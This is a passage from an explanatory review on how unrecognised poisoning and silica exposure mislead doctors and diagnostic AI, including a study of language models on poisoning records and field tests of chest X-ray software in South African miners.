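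Malaria was a sensible first guess because it is common in the region. Even a model trained on children from the same villages could have missed the lead poisoning, because ore processing grew rapidly when gold prices rose in 2009 and 2010. Records from a few years earlier would have contained many malaria cases and probably little or no severe lead poisoning. Training data can therefore become outdated even when a model is used in the same place the data came from.

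Severe lead poisoning can cause convulsions. Lead that builds up slowly in a child often causes few early symptoms but later causes lasting problems with thinking and behaviour, according to Dervišević, Ajanović and colleagues' review *Paediatric poisoning fatalities* (2026). A model that screens for developmental disorders could easily attribute these problems to a cause other than lead, though this is an inference.

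Doctors sometimes recognise lead poisoning quickly. In 2007, hospitals around Leipzig in Germany admitted 29 patients with abdominal cramps, anaemia and other classic signs, including stippled red cells and a dark line along the gums. Erren, Glenewinkel and colleagues (2025) report in *Principles of environmental medicine* that the doctors soon made the diagnosis, but that it took eight weeks to find the source, which was marijuana to which someone had added lead. Asking about exposure has limits in such a case, because patients can't report lead they don't know about, but doctors who understood the findings could make the diagnosis from those alone.

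### Arsenic

Arsenic binds to sulphur-containing groups in enzymes throughout the body and interferes with cells' energy production. Nerve damage usually appears one to three weeks after the poisoning and affects the feet and hands first. It can closely resemble Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves.

*A case report of arsenic-induced peripheral neuropathy misdiagnosed as Guillain-Barré syndrome* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 58-year-old man in China whose legs became weak and numb in September 2022. His spinal fluid contained slightly too much protein and no white cells, a combination that supports Guillain-Barré syndrome but also occurs in arsenic poisoning. A blood test was weakly positive for an antibody against nerve tissue. The first hospital diagnosed Guillain-Barré syndrome and gave him steroids and donor antibodies, but he got worse. A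 second hospital suspected a chronic form of the disease and gave him more of the same treatment.

Doctors at a third hospital noticed thickened skin on his toes and heels, dark pigmentation below his knees and pale lines across his nails. More than two months after the first symptoms, they found high levels of arsenic in his hair and nails. The arsenic in his urine was low, because urine reflects recent exposure while hair and nails retain arsenic for longer. A model given only the urine result would therefore have had evidence against the right diagnosis. The doctors suspected a haemorrhoid medicine from a local clinic, but the clinic denied that it contained arsenic and nobody could test it.

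The doctors in this case reconsidered their diagnosis because treatment failed, as had happened with the Taiwanese farmer and the first children in Zamfara. A diagnostic model that answers before treatment begins doesn't have that evidence.

The distinguishing signs may also be missing from a model's input. A program that interprets nerve tests or spinal fluid has no data on the patient's skin. The patient's mental state is another possible clue. *Altered mental status in "Guillain-Barré syndrome"* lists arsenic and thallium among the poisons that cause both rapid paralysis and disturbed brain function, and notes that the full set of signs can take one to two weeks to appear.

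Exposure affects people differently, which makes the pattern harder to learn. *Research progress on arsenic, arsenic-containing medicinal materials, and arsenic-containing preparations* cites a pipeline leak at a copper smelter that overexposed 104 workers. After 17 days in hospital, 45 had nerve damage, and 25 had slower nerve conduction. A model that relied on slow conduction would have missed most of the exposed workers.

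In 1900, arsenic in beer poisoned over 6,000 people in England and killed more than 70, according to *Alcoholic cardiomyopathy*. Doctors first blamed alcohol, because nearly all the patients drank beer and alcohol can damage nerves in much the same way as arsenic. *Progress in Neurology* (1901) recounts that Ernest Reynolds, a Manchester doctor, suspected arsenic because many patients also had rashes, thickened skin and dark pigmentation, which alcohol does not cause. Investigators traced the arsenic to brewing sugars from a single firm, which supplied 200 breweries.

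Doctors in other towns had made other diagnoses. Two doctors in Chester attributed some cases to beriberi, a vitamin deficiency that affects the nerves and heart. In *Arsenic in Beer*, Bampton (1901) admitted that he had first blamed influenza for cases in Ilkley, Yorkshire, while others suspected the after-effects of diphtheria. *Progress in Neurology* adds that the early rash could be mistaken for measles or scarlet fever, and the later pigmentation for Addison's disease, a disorder of the adrenal glands. The diagnosis therefore depended on which symptoms stood out and which diseases the doctors had in mind.

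The error probably began long before the epidemic. *The Place of Arsenic in the Production of Disease* (1902) concludes that much of the "alcoholic neuritis" common around Manchester was arsenic poisoning, though it warns against blaming arsenic for every case. Many reference diagnoses taken from Manchester's hospital records of the 1890s would therefore be wrong.

The doctors of 1900 also drew a clue from the number of patients. In a recent case, the clue was that the patients were related. *A Tale of Three Siblings* (Mishra, Baishya and colleagues, 2026) describes two sisters and a brother who developed nerve damage, skin changes and anaemia, and who were all taking the same homeopathic medicine. Nerve damage with anaemia in one person might suggest vitamin B12 deficiency, but three cases in one family suggest a shared cause. A model that scores patients one at a time cannot take a sibling's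 illness into account unless someone includes it in the patient's record.

### Manganese and mercury

Manganese is an essential nutrient, but welders, miners and smelter workers can inhale too much of it. The excess collects in the basal ganglia, parts of the brain that help control movement, and can cause slowness, stiffness and an unsteady walk. Doctors look for the same signs when they diagnose Parkinson's disease. Patients with manganese poisoning tend to have less tremor at rest and to respond poorly to levodopa, the main drug for Parkinson's. But a model that classifies patients from videos of them walking has no information about their response to levodopa or their work history, so it might reasonably classify patients with either condition as having Parkinson's.

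Mercury also reaches the brain. Gorini and Tonacci (2024), in *Metal Toxicity and Dementia Including Frontotemporal Dementia*, explain that mercury, lead and arsenic all generate damaging free radicals and disable proteins by binding to their sulphur groups. Mercury poisoning can cause tremor, numbness, poor coordination, and changes in mood or memory that resemble a psychiatric or degenerative disease. It can also raise blood pressure and increase adrenaline-like hormones in the urine, a finding that doctors use as evidence of phaeochromocytoma, a rare adrenal tumour. The urine test can therefore support the wrong diagnosis, as the porphyrin test can in lead poisoning.

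The argument for these two metals is weaker than for lead and arsenic because it rests on their known toxic effects, not on outbreaks with records of the first diagnoses. Patients' past exposure to metals is also hard to establish, which Gorini and Tonacci give as one reason why research on metals and frontotemporal dementia remains inconclusive.

### Carbon monoxide and the pulse oximeter

The farmer's blood count and the Chinese patient's spinal fluid results were ambiguous but accurate, whereas in carbon monoxide poisoning the input itself can be wrong. Faulty heaters, engines and fires produce the gas, which has no smell or colour and binds to haemoglobin about 220 times as strongly as oxygen does. The resulting carboxyhaemoglobin cannot carry oxygen, so the patient's tissues get too little.

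A standard pulse oximeter estimates oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, by shining red and infrared light through a finger and comparing how much of each the blood absorbs. Two wavelengths can distinguish haemoglobin with oxygen from haemoglobin without it, but cannot identify a third kind. Carboxyhaemoglobin, which is haemoglobin bound to carbon monoxide, absorbs red light much as oxygen-carrying haemoglobin does, so the device counts it as oxygenated. Suppose 68% of a patient's haemoglobin carries oxygen, 30% carries carbon monoxide and 2% carries neither. The display would show a saturation in the mid to high 90s instead of 68%.

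Any model that takes this reading as an input receives a normal value for a patient who is short of oxygen. A warning score that adds points for low saturation would add none. An OOD detector can't identify the error from the reading alone, because a false 97% is the same number as a true 97%. More training data from the same device would not separate them either, so a different measurement is needed.

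Blood tests and skin probes that use several wavelengths of light can measure carboxyhaemoglobin. In *Diagnosis of carbon monoxide exposure in clinical research and practice*, Moss, Matthews and colleagues (2025) found six studies that compared the probes with blood tests, five of which reported acceptable agreement. But someone has to suspect carbon monoxide before ordering the test, and the usual symptoms of headache, dizziness, nausea and tiredness could easily suggest flu or migraine.

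A carboxyhaemoglobin result also depends on when the blood is drawn. *MANAGEMENT OF ACUTE INTOXICATION WITH CARBON MONOXIDE* (2025), a position statement by Anand, Pawlas and colleagues, gives the half-life of carboxyhaemoglobin as about 320 minutes in ordinary air and less than 90 minutes on pure oxygen. A patient who starts at 20% and breathes pure oxygen for 90 minutes on the way to hospital would therefore arrive with less than 10%. The level is also a poor guide to severity. Anand and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,323 patients in which it did not correlate consistently with symptoms.

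Even an accurate carboxyhaemoglobin measurement is hard to interpret without information about exposure. Regular smokers can have a level of 5 to 12% from smoking alone, so a result of 8% could come from cigarettes or a faulty boiler. Moss and colleagues found that studies and guidelines set the threshold for an abnormal result anywhere from above 1% to above 9% in non-smokers, and from above 5% to above 15% in smokers. A developer would have to choose one of these thresholds to label the training cases, and the choice would change which patients counted as poisoned.

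Some effects of carbon monoxide poisoning appear only after the gas has left the body. Anand and colleagues estimate that 10 to 30% of survivors later return to hospital with problems such as memory loss, psychiatric symptoms or difficulty moving. They describe a 48-year-old man who went home free of symptoms and came back a month later with an unsteady walk, incontinence and cognitive decline. Doctors who see these three symptoms together usually think of normal-pressure hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. His CT scan was normal, but an MRI scan showed widespread damage to the white matter. His doctors knew he had been exposed to carbon monoxide, but no blood test at that stage would have revealed it.

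### Language models on poisoning cases

Language models can read doctors' notes, so in principle they can use details that have no separate field in the medical record, such as a patient's work or a herbal medicine. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, tested the November 2025 versions of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the records of 256 patients with acute poisoning at a hospital in Hubei, China. Each model received the notes of the doctors who first saw the patient and wrote the senior doctor's first ward-round record. Three emergency physicians scored these records and the real ones without knowing which were which, giving up to five points each for the case summary, diagnosis, alternative diagnoses, treatment plan and prognosis.

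| Type of poison | Patients | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 110 | 23.34 | 24.23 | 23.79 |
| Pesticides | 48 | 22.78 | 23.92 | 23.77 |
| Gas, mainly carbon monoxide | 32 | 24.29 | 24.42 | 23.95 |
| Biological toxins | 31 | 22.53 | 23.97 | 24.26 |
| Other | 35 | 23.70 | 24.01 | 23.80 |
| All | 256 | 23.30 | 24.14 | 23.86 |

All the average scores were high. DeepSeek came first overall, partly because it wrote fuller lists of alternative diagnoses and more detailed prognoses. The physicians scored best on the diagnosis itself, with 4.86 out of 5, compared with 4.69 for DeepSeek and 4.43 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 sometimes listed the correct diagnosis among the alternatives instead of putting it first.

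GPT-5.1 did worst on pesticides and biological toxins such as wasp venom. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these poisonings are more common in China and that DeepSeek may have learned more from Chinese sources. If so, GPT-5.1 should trail DeepSeek mainly on these poisons. It trailed by 1.14 points on pesticides and 1.44 on biological toxins, but also by 0.89 on drugs, and drug overdoses are common in many countries. The gap was 0.55 points wider for biological toxins than for drugs, which could easily be chance, because the published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.4 for that difference if the records are treated as independent.

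DeepSeek also scored 0.29 points below the local doctors on biological toxins, though it scored 0.44 points above them on drugs. Doctors in Hubei may be good at treating wasp stings, or such cases may be harder for any language model.

The two models also ran under different conditions. The researchers gave each model one attempt per patient, but they used DeepSeek through a programming interface, with a low randomness setting, and GPT-5.1 through its public website. These differences could account for part of GPT-5.1's lower overall score, though it is less clear why they would matter more for wasp stings than for carbon monoxide. Formatting may also have lowered the score, since GPT-5.1's errors included a chief complaint that didn't follow the standard style for medical records. The regional explanation is plausible, but testing it would require running both models with the same settings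 on equally difficult cases, some with poisons common in China and some with poisons common elsewhere.

The models left out more than the physicians did, averaging 1.62 omissions per record for DeepSeek and 1.45 for GPT-5.1, compared with 0.68 for the physicians. The models' omissions included changes in vital signs and important findings from abdominal examinations. A summary that drops an odd detail may remove the only clue to a hidden exposure. Invented details were about equally common in all three groups.

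The reviewers judged that eight of DeepSeek's records (3.1%), five of GPT-5.1's (2%) and two of the physicians' (0.8%) could cause permanent harm or worse. Zhu and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.02), but a standard chi-squared test on the same counts gives a P value of about 0.16. They report no significant difference in average harm scores, which were 0.82 for DeepSeek, 0.71 for GPT-5.1 and 0.45 for the physicians, yet the published means and standard deviations imply a clear one. The figures therefore support a somewhat higher average potential for harm in the models' records more strongly than a higher rate of dangerous records.

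None of this tests whether a language model can recognise a poisoning that nobody suspects. Every patient had a confirmed diagnosis of acute poisoning, and the researchers excluded chronic poisoning. The Taiwanese farmer, with a month of pain and no mention of pills, would not have resembled these cases.

A more relevant test would reveal the exposure only if the model asked about it. Researchers could build one from published cases, with an actor or a program playing the farmer and mentioning the pills only if asked about medicines. The test could record whether the model asks about work, home and drinking water, and whether the answers change its diagnosis. It would also need patients with ordinary abdominal pain, since a model that suspected lead in everyone would otherwise get a perfect score. Research on language models in occupational medicine began only recently. In *Critical evaluation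 of applications of artificial intelligence based linguistic models*, Santos and Victória (2024) found just one earlier study, which compared ChatGPT with human experts. They thought such models could help doctors identify risks at work, but advised against using them yet as a first point of contact for workers in Brazil.

### From case reports to error rates

Published cases are a skewed sample of poisonings. They leave out patients whose poisoning nobody recognised, which makes mistakes look rarer than they are. They also tend to leave out patients whose doctors recognised the poisoning at once, because there is less to write about, and this makes mistakes look more common. The reports alone don't show which effect is larger. They rarely state how many patients with the same symptoms had the ordinary disease instead.

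A model's error rate depends on how many patients with a given set of findings are poisoned and on what the model predicts for them. Shabani and colleagues reported how many patients with unexplained abdominal pain were poisoned at one hospital, but finding out what a model would predict requires running it on the patients' data. The model might do better than the doctors if its training data included enough correctly diagnosed cases for it to learn, for instance, that anaemia, constipation and a normal CT scan together suggest lead. It might also do worse, because it cannot go back and ask patients about the pills. Researchers have run such tests for silica dust.

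## Field tests of chest X-ray software in silica-exposed miners

Nearly all tests of CAD programs on silica-exposed people come from South Africa, which has too few specialists to read the X-rays of its former gold miners. *CAD Technology for Detection of Occupational Lung Diseases* (Kistnasamy, 2026), written by the country's compensation commissioner for miners' lung disease, reports 38,954 claims for silicosis and about 90,000 for TB between roughly 1980 and 2024.

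### How silica changes both the X-ray and the risk of TB

Macrophages are cells in the lung that swallow dust and bacteria. Silica particles injure them and cause inflammation, and scar tissue builds up in small nodules, each with a core of whorled collagen fibres and a thin rim of dust-filled macrophages. Nodules can merge into masses many centimetres across. The injury also makes TB more likely, because macrophages are among the body's first defences against the TB bacterium. *Silicotuberculosis* (Ehrlich, Murray and colleagues, 2024) reviews laboratory experiments in which silica changed how infected macrophages died, so that they released live bacteria.

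On an X-ray, silicosis usually appears as round shadows 2 to 6 mm across, spread evenly through the upper and middle parts of both lungs. TB also usually affects the upper lungs, but it tends to affect one side more than the other and to reach the very top. These differences help distinguish the two diseases in textbook cases, but one form of TB fills both lungs with nodules of 1 to 3 mm and can look much the same as widespread silicosis. Merged silicotic nodules can also resemble the large scars that TB leaves.

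Silicosis and TB can each hide the other on a chest X-ray. Early TB is hard to pick out among silicotic nodules, and old TB can shrink and distort a lung until the silicosis pattern is no longer recognisable. Some specialists suspect that silica makes TB more nodular, in which case a miner's TB would look more like silicosis than other people's TB does.

X-rays taken months apart can sometimes distinguish TB from silicosis. Ehrlich, Murray and colleagues describe a former gold miner with silicosis whose doctors treated him for TB in 2012 without laboratory confirmation. After treatment, a cloudy area in his upper left lung had cleared and left a cavity, but the dense nodules elsewhere had not changed. The cloudy area was therefore probably active TB, and the nodules were mainly silicosis. Software that scores one X-ray at a time cannot make this comparison. Specialists may also be unable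 to tell the diseases apart. *Difficulties in distinguishing silicosis and pulmonary tuberculosis* (Maboso, 2023) describes four gold miners whose diagnoses were hard to settle. The screening programme, which examined about 2,700 former miners, could not offer CT scans.

Ehrlich, Akugizibwe and colleagues (2021), in *The association between silica exposure, silicosis and tuberculosis*, pooled eight studies and found that people with silicosis had 4.0 times the risk of active TB (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 5.6). They also found a risk ratio of 1.9 for silica exposure in five studies that excluded silicosis or adjusted for it, but they have low confidence in this figure because the studies disagreed and often estimated exposure indirectly.

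Silica exposure raises the risk of TB even in people without visible silicosis, and X-rays miss almost 60% of the silicosis that pathologists find at autopsy. A miner can therefore have a raised risk of TB even when his X-ray shows no trace of his exposure. Software that receives only the image cannot take that risk into account.

Silica thus changes both what the findings mean, which is concept shift, and how common the disease is. The hypothetical program described earlier has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, so about 6% of its positive results are correct when 2% of people have TB. If 8% of a group with silicosis have active TB, but their scars reduce the specificity to 40%, the program raises false alarms for twice as large a share of the people without TB, yet about 12% of its positive results are correct. Doctors could therefore conclude that the program had become worse or better,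 depending on whether they looked only at specificity or only at the share of correct positives.

### Two tests on gold miners

The first test of computer-aided detection (CAD) on these miners, published in 2020, used 330 X-rays and four commercial systems. A follow-up by much of the same team, *Accuracy of Computer-Aided Detection of Occupational Lung Disease*, summarises the results. Three of the four systems separated abnormal X-rays from normal ones with an AUC above 0.85. The AUCs fell to between about 0.65 and 0.81 when the systems had to tell TB from silicosis, or TB alone from TB with silicosis.

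The team had selected most of these images from a compensation archive, which probably favoured clear pictures and clear-cut diagnoses and so made the task easier than in a clinic. But for 86% of the images, the official compensation committee had made the reference diagnosis, and its members also had information about the miner's TB history, current TB tests and length of service. The software had only the X-ray, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from missing information rather than from misreading the image. The fall is still a fair warning, because a program that reads only the image would lack the same information in a clinic.

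For the follow-up, Ehrlich, Barker and colleagues used consecutive X-rays rather than selected ones, taking 501 images from screening days at three rural sites between November 2019 and February 2020. The miners' median age was 62, and those with confirmed service records had worked in mining for a median of 21 years. One specialist read all the images, and two others read them together and agreed on a second set of diagnoses. None of the three readers had any other information about the miners.

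The team tested CAD4TB version 7, its companion program CAD4Silicosis, and a competing program, XrayAME. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is the result measured against the single reader and the second is the result measured against the two who read together.

| Finding | Program | AUC | Specificity at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TB, old or active | CAD4TB | above 0.85 for both | 71.6%, 73.1% |
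| TB, old or active | XrayAME | above 0.85 for both | 67.4%, 60.3% |
| Silicosis, with or without TB | CAD4Silicosis | 0.908, 0.861 | 77.0%, 63.6% |
| Any abnormality | XrayAME | 0.889, 0.881 | 60.6%, 60.2% |

WHO's minimum target for a TB screening test is 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. CAD4TB met this target against both sets of readings, and CAD4Silicosis met it against one. The comparison is imprecise because the target is for active TB, while the study also counted old, healed TB. The researchers also chose each threshold after seeing the results, whereas a clinic has to choose one in advance.

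The readers often disagreed. The single reader found probable or definite TB on 128 X-rays, and the pair found it on 216. Kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0 when two readers agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.66 for any possible TB, 0.50 for silicosis including borderline cases, and only 0.32 for the two diseases together. No program could match both sets of readings closely, and the study cannot show which set was more accurate.

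The researchers scored the two diseases together by averaging the TB and silicosis scores, which gave AUCs of 0.883 and 0.839. Averaging is a crude way to detect a combination, because a miner who scores 90 for TB and 10 for silicosis gets the same result as one who scores 50 for each. The AUCs are good despite this, but the readers agreed so little that it is hard to say what the program was matching.

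The overall results may also hide how often the software mistook silicosis for TB. According to the single reader, 288 of the 501 X-rays had no sign of TB, and only 45 of those showed silicosis. At a specificity of 71.6%, CAD4TB gave about 82 false alarms, which could have included all 45 X-rays that showed silicosis without TB.

The AUC also averages over everyone in the comparison group. If CAD4TB had an AUC of only 0.5 for ranking TB above silicosis, but 0.92 against the other 243 X-rays, its overall AUC would still be about 0.85. The published figures are consistent with this example, but the program may have done much better. A separate false-alarm rate for the 45 miners would show whether it did.

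### Why the favourable results matter

The training data for these programs did not include the 501 X-rays, but most of the training images came from compensation examinations of former gold miners. TB software has generally been trained on X-rays of people with little or no silicosis, so these programs are exceptions. The study therefore tested how TB software performs when its training data include the exposed population.

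The theory would predict these good results. CAD4Silicosis matched specialists' readings well even though 43% to 53% of the miners had possible signs of TB. This is evidence against the more pessimistic argument that silicosis and TB look too alike for any program to recognise either in a miner. For silica, at least, the limits of the X-ray do not entirely explain the failure, and better training data may reduce it.

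The study does not prove that local training caused the good results, because the researchers did not test a version of the program trained without the miners' images. A comparison with the 2020 test does not settle the question either, because the two tests used different images and reference diagnoses, and the follow-up did not repeat the hardest task, which was separating TB alone from silicosis.

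### The same software in the general population

Studies of South Africans outside the mines used laboratory tests of sputum as the reference, which makes them stronger evidence on active TB. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 commercial products on 774 people from a national survey, 258 of whom had TB. The best product, Lunit, had an AUC of 0.90, and three products scored below 0.80. *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) tested only CAD4TB, on 501 people with TB and 938 without. The two studies may share some participants, since Qin and two co-authors also supplied data for the later one.

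All three research teams tested version 7 of CAD4TB, so its results can be set side by side.

| Study | People | Reference diagnosis | AUC | Specificity at about 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich, Barker and colleagues | Former gold miners | Specialists' X-ray readings | above 0.85 | 72–73% |
| Qin and colleagues | National survey | Sputum tests | 0.84–0.86 | 56% |
| Scott and colleagues | Community screening | Sputum tests | 0.83 | 45% |

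The program's reported specificity was highest in the miners, who should have been the hardest group to classify. The most likely explanation is that their results were compared with specialists' diagnoses and not with sputum tests, which would expose errors that the program shares with the specialists. The people without TB in the national survey were also difficult cases, because they all had symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, and survey doctors had graded 61% of their X-rays as suggestive of TB. Training on miners' images may also have helped. The specificity of 72–73% is therefore weak evidence of how often CAD4TB would be right about active TB in a miner.

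Evidence from human readers suggests that the specificity for active TB would be much lower. Ehrlich, Murray and colleagues cite a study of former gold miners that compared X-ray readings with a molecular sputum test. The X-rays detected most of the TB but had low specificity, particularly in miners with silicosis or lung damage from earlier TB. In an older study of working miners who were screened regularly, X-rays missed most of the TB, perhaps because earlier screening had already found the obvious cases.

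Old TB is the closest measured parallel to silicosis, because it also leaves permanent scars that a program can misclassify as active disease. Qin and colleagues found that qXR, at a threshold of 0.5, had a specificity of 87% in people who had never had TB and 37% in people who had. Its sensitivity was higher in people with earlier TB, at 87% compared with 77%. Both differences would be expected if scars raise the score whether or not the disease has returned.

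Setting separate thresholds for people with and without earlier TB did not solve the problem. qXR reached 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 0.14 in people without earlier TB and 0.34 in people with it, but its specificity was then 66% and 33%, respectively. A separate threshold for miners might likewise restore the desired sensitivity but leave most of the false alarms.

Scott and colleagues found a similar weakness in CAD4TB, whose AUC was 0.77 in people who had had TB before and 0.84 in others. The AUC was also 0.76 both in people over 55 and in people with HIV, compared with 0.85 in younger people and in those without HIV. In Qin and colleagues' study, 11 of the 12 products did better in people under 35 than in people of 55 or over, but the differences by HIV status were small enough to be due to chance. Former miners are often old, and many have had TB or have HIV. A program could therefore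 do badly in a group of miners even if silica had no effect on its scores.

Neither study could isolate the effect of silica. Qin and colleagues say they had too little data to analyse silicosis. Mining may have caused some of the older people's scars, but the results do not show how many.

*Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2021) found that the X-ray machine used affected the accuracy of some programs. If miners are X-rayed at different clinics from everyone else, a difference in accuracy between the two groups could come from the machines. Most programs also did worse in people who had had TB before, as they did in South Africa.

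Human readers have trouble with these X-rays too. In Scott and colleagues' study, an expert who looked for any abnormality had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 50%, while CAD4TB had a specificity of 54% at nearly the same sensitivity. Kistnasamy reports that almost all the programs with European certification did at least as well on images from the national survey as radiologists from Britain, the United States, India and Nigeria. The case against using CAD on miners is therefore weaker where a general radiologist would otherwise read the X-ray than where a specialist who knows the miner's history would.

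Adding work history to the software produced marginal gains for some products in the general population, but among the 501 miners, neither age nor length of service significantly improved the AUC. Neither result rules out a benefit. Few people in a general sample have worked with silica, so work history cannot change many scores. Nearly all the miners had a long history of heavy exposure, so it could do little to distinguish them. Exposure data should help most in a clinic that sees both miners and other patients, but neither test was done in such a clinic.

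### The map of miners' X-rays

Terespolsky and colleagues examined how a public TB model trained on international images processes X-rays. The model converts each X-ray into a long list of numbers before it gives an answer. The researchers ran it on two sets of images, one from about 2,000 miners whose compensation claims had recently been assessed and one from an international TB collection. They then used a technique called t-SNE to plot the lists on a two-dimensional map, where X-rays with similar lists appear close together.

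The international X-rays formed separate groups with and without TB, but the miners' X-rays formed a single cluster, with TB-positive and TB-negative images mixed together. The only international images near that cluster were a few with TB. The model therefore represented X-rays of miners without TB as more similar to international X-rays with TB than to those without it. This would tend to produce false alarms, although the researchers did not report how often it did.

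The map is a useful illustration but weak evidence about silica itself. T-SNE keeps close neighbours together well, but the distances between clusters can mislead. The miners' images also differed from the international ones in equipment, country and amount of old TB, any of which could have produced a separate cluster. The TB labels came from the compensation process and mostly described inactive disease, so even a good detector of active TB might have failed to separate the images labelled TB from the rest. A fairer comparison would add X-rays, taken on the same machines, of South Africans who had never worked with silica, including some with scars from earlier TB. The map does suggest a difficulty for out-of-distribution detectors, which might flag every miner alike.

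In a second experiment, the researchers halved the resolution of the images. Accuracy for silicosis fell by up to 5%, while accuracy for TB stayed the same or rose slightly. This makes sense because silicotic nodules are often only a few millimetres across, and TB tends to cause larger changes. Developers often shrink images to save computing power. If they check only the accuracy for TB, they could discard the detail needed to recognise silicosis without noticing. The effect was modest, though, and the researchers have not yet published the full results.

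The third experiment used only international images, because the miners' X-rays lacked marks showing where the nodules were. It compared three models by mapping which parts of an X-ray most influenced their answers. Two models had almost the same accuracy, about 80%, but in the example shown only one of them relied on the area containing the nodule. The third model was 95% accurate, but in its example it relied on a letter "J" placed in the corner of the image. Single examples cannot establish how often each model made such errors, but these illustrate why a high score on miners' X-rays would need checking. If one clinic sees most of the silicosis patients, a model might learn to recognise that clinic's markings instead of the disease.

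### Adapting a model or building one locally

Developers with a small local dataset usually use transfer learning, which means they take a model already trained on a large collection of images and continue training it on local ones. Terespolsky and colleagues argue that this is not enough for miners. Good local images are scarce, a model trained on few cases of both diseases may not learn to distinguish them, and earlier research suggests that biases from the original training can persist after the adaptation. They want public institutions in southern Africa to develop complete systems from local data and to publish the models and their failures.

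Their experiments support the need for local data more clearly than the need to build a new model from scratch, because they did not compare an adapted model with one built locally. The best published results for silicosis favor adapting an existing model. They come from CAD4Silicosis, a commercial program built on CAD4TB and trained mostly on images from miners. This approach resembles transfer learning, and it worked fairly well, at least when measured against the readers' assessments.

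There is also an economic argument for public development. Silicosis is common in some mining regions but rare worldwide, so a company has little to gain from software that detects it. Local development would also let researchers examine a model's training data, which they usually cannot do with commercial products. Some companies have nonetheless shown interest. Kistnasamy lists silicosis among the findings reported by Genki, qXR and CAD4TB's companion program. He adds that work to validate software for silicosis is still under way, including a planned study in mining companies' clinics that will measure the effects on accuracy, efficiency and doctors' decisions.

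A direct test of the training-data explanation would compare two versions of one program that differed only in whether they had been trained on miners' X-rays. Researchers would run both on X-rays from miners with silicosis alone, active TB alone, both diseases and neither, using sputum tests to establish who had active TB and CT scans to help identify silicosis. A comparison group from the same clinics, with old TB but no silica exposure, would help separate the effect of silica from that of scarring in general. If the version trained without miners' X-rays gave many more false alarms in the silicosis group, missing exposure data would be the clear cause.

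### What happens after a wrong score

In a screening programme, a high CAD score should lead to a sputum test before any treatment. Scott and colleagues calculate that if 1% of 10,000 people had TB, CAD4TB at its most sensitive setting would flag about 5,500 people without the disease and miss 10 of the 100 who had it. Most of the false alarms would waste money and time but do little medical harm. Some evidence suggests that sputum tests remain reliable in exposed patients. Ehrlich, Murray and colleagues cite a study of gold miners in which silicosis did not reduce the sensitivity of microscopy or culture for active TB. Researchers have not yet established whether the newer molecular tests work as well in miners who have both silicosis and HIV.

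The danger is greater where sputum tests are hard to get, or where doctors distrust a negative result and treat for TB anyway. South Africa's National Institute for Occupational Health warns in *A short guide on the radiologic features of silicosis and silicotuberculosis* that relying on X-rays can then lead to unnecessary treatment and keep doctors from considering other diagnoses. TB drugs have side effects, and a miner whose silicosis is treated as TB may keep working in the dust. A high CAD score could make such treatment more likely, but none of the field tests followed patients to find out.

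A wrong reading can also cost a miner money. South African law allows compensation for silicosis whenever doctors diagnose it, but for TB alone only if they diagnosed the active disease during employment or within a year afterwards. If software led an assessor to mistake a long-retired miner's silicosis for old TB, the miner could lose his claim. Based on Kistnasamy's totals, payments averaged about 44,000 rand for silicosis, 56,000 for permanent damage from TB and 2,900 for temporary illness from TB.

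### India

The same confusion affects a much larger workforce in India, where about 11.5 million people work in jobs with silica exposure, according to Ehrlich, Akugizibwe and colleagues. *Preventable yet persistent*, a recent review of silicosis policy, estimates that over 50 million will be at risk by 2026. Roy, Bardhan and colleagues (2023), in *Silico-tuberculosis amidst COVID-19 pandemic*, report that doctors have missed cases because silicosis and tuberculosis resemble each other. Many workers have both diseases, including 24% of the former stone grinders in one study.

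*Silicosis Diagnosed Using Transbronchial Lung Biopsy*, from a region where TB is common, shows how doctors can begin to mistake silicosis for TB. A 63-year-old man came to hospital with bleeding from the upper gut, and his doctors incidentally found fine lines and nodules in his lungs. They tested him for TB although he had no cough. They learned only later that he had spent three decades laying mosaic tiles without protection, and a CT scan and biopsy then confirmed silicosis. A TB program would have had the same X-ray but no record of his work.

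Misread X-rays could also distort the records that developers use to train models. In an Indian follow-up study that Ehrlich, Murray and colleagues cite, 59% of TB patients with silicosis relapsed after treatment, compared with 20% of those without silicosis. Silicosis probably does make TB harder to cure. But if doctors diagnosed some relapses from X-rays alone, part of the difference could come from silicotic shadows mistaken for TB. A model trained on those records would learn to make the same mistake.

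This problem is relevant to Rajasthan, which has some of India's worst clusters of silicosis and has introduced AI into the certification of silicosis patients. The easiest evaluation would compare the system's decisions with doctors' earlier certificates, but high agreement could mean only that the software repeats the doctors' mistakes. A more informative evaluation would include stone workers with confirmed TB and no silicosis, and workers with silicosis whom doctors had previously treated for TB. It would report how many workers the system certified in each group, and specialists would re-examine a sample of those the system rejected.

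## Cohort studies of heart-risk scores, metals and air pollution

Metals and air pollution lack field tests like those on the miners. The closest substitute is research on cardiovascular risk scores, which estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next several years and help doctors decide who should take preventive drugs such as statins. These scores predict disease rather than diagnose it, so they bear on diagnostic models only by analogy. Like a diagnostic model, a score that omits an exposure averages over exposed and unexposed people. But lead and air pollution add to the risk of heart disease without imitating it, so these studies can't show what happens when an exposure produces the same findings as the disease.

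### How a score can rank people well and still be too low

American cardiology guidelines introduced the best-known score, the Pooled Cohort Equations, in 2013. According to the review *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Models and Scores in the Era of Personalized Medicine*, the equations estimate the 10-year risk of a first heart attack, stroke or death from coronary disease, using inputs that include age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking.

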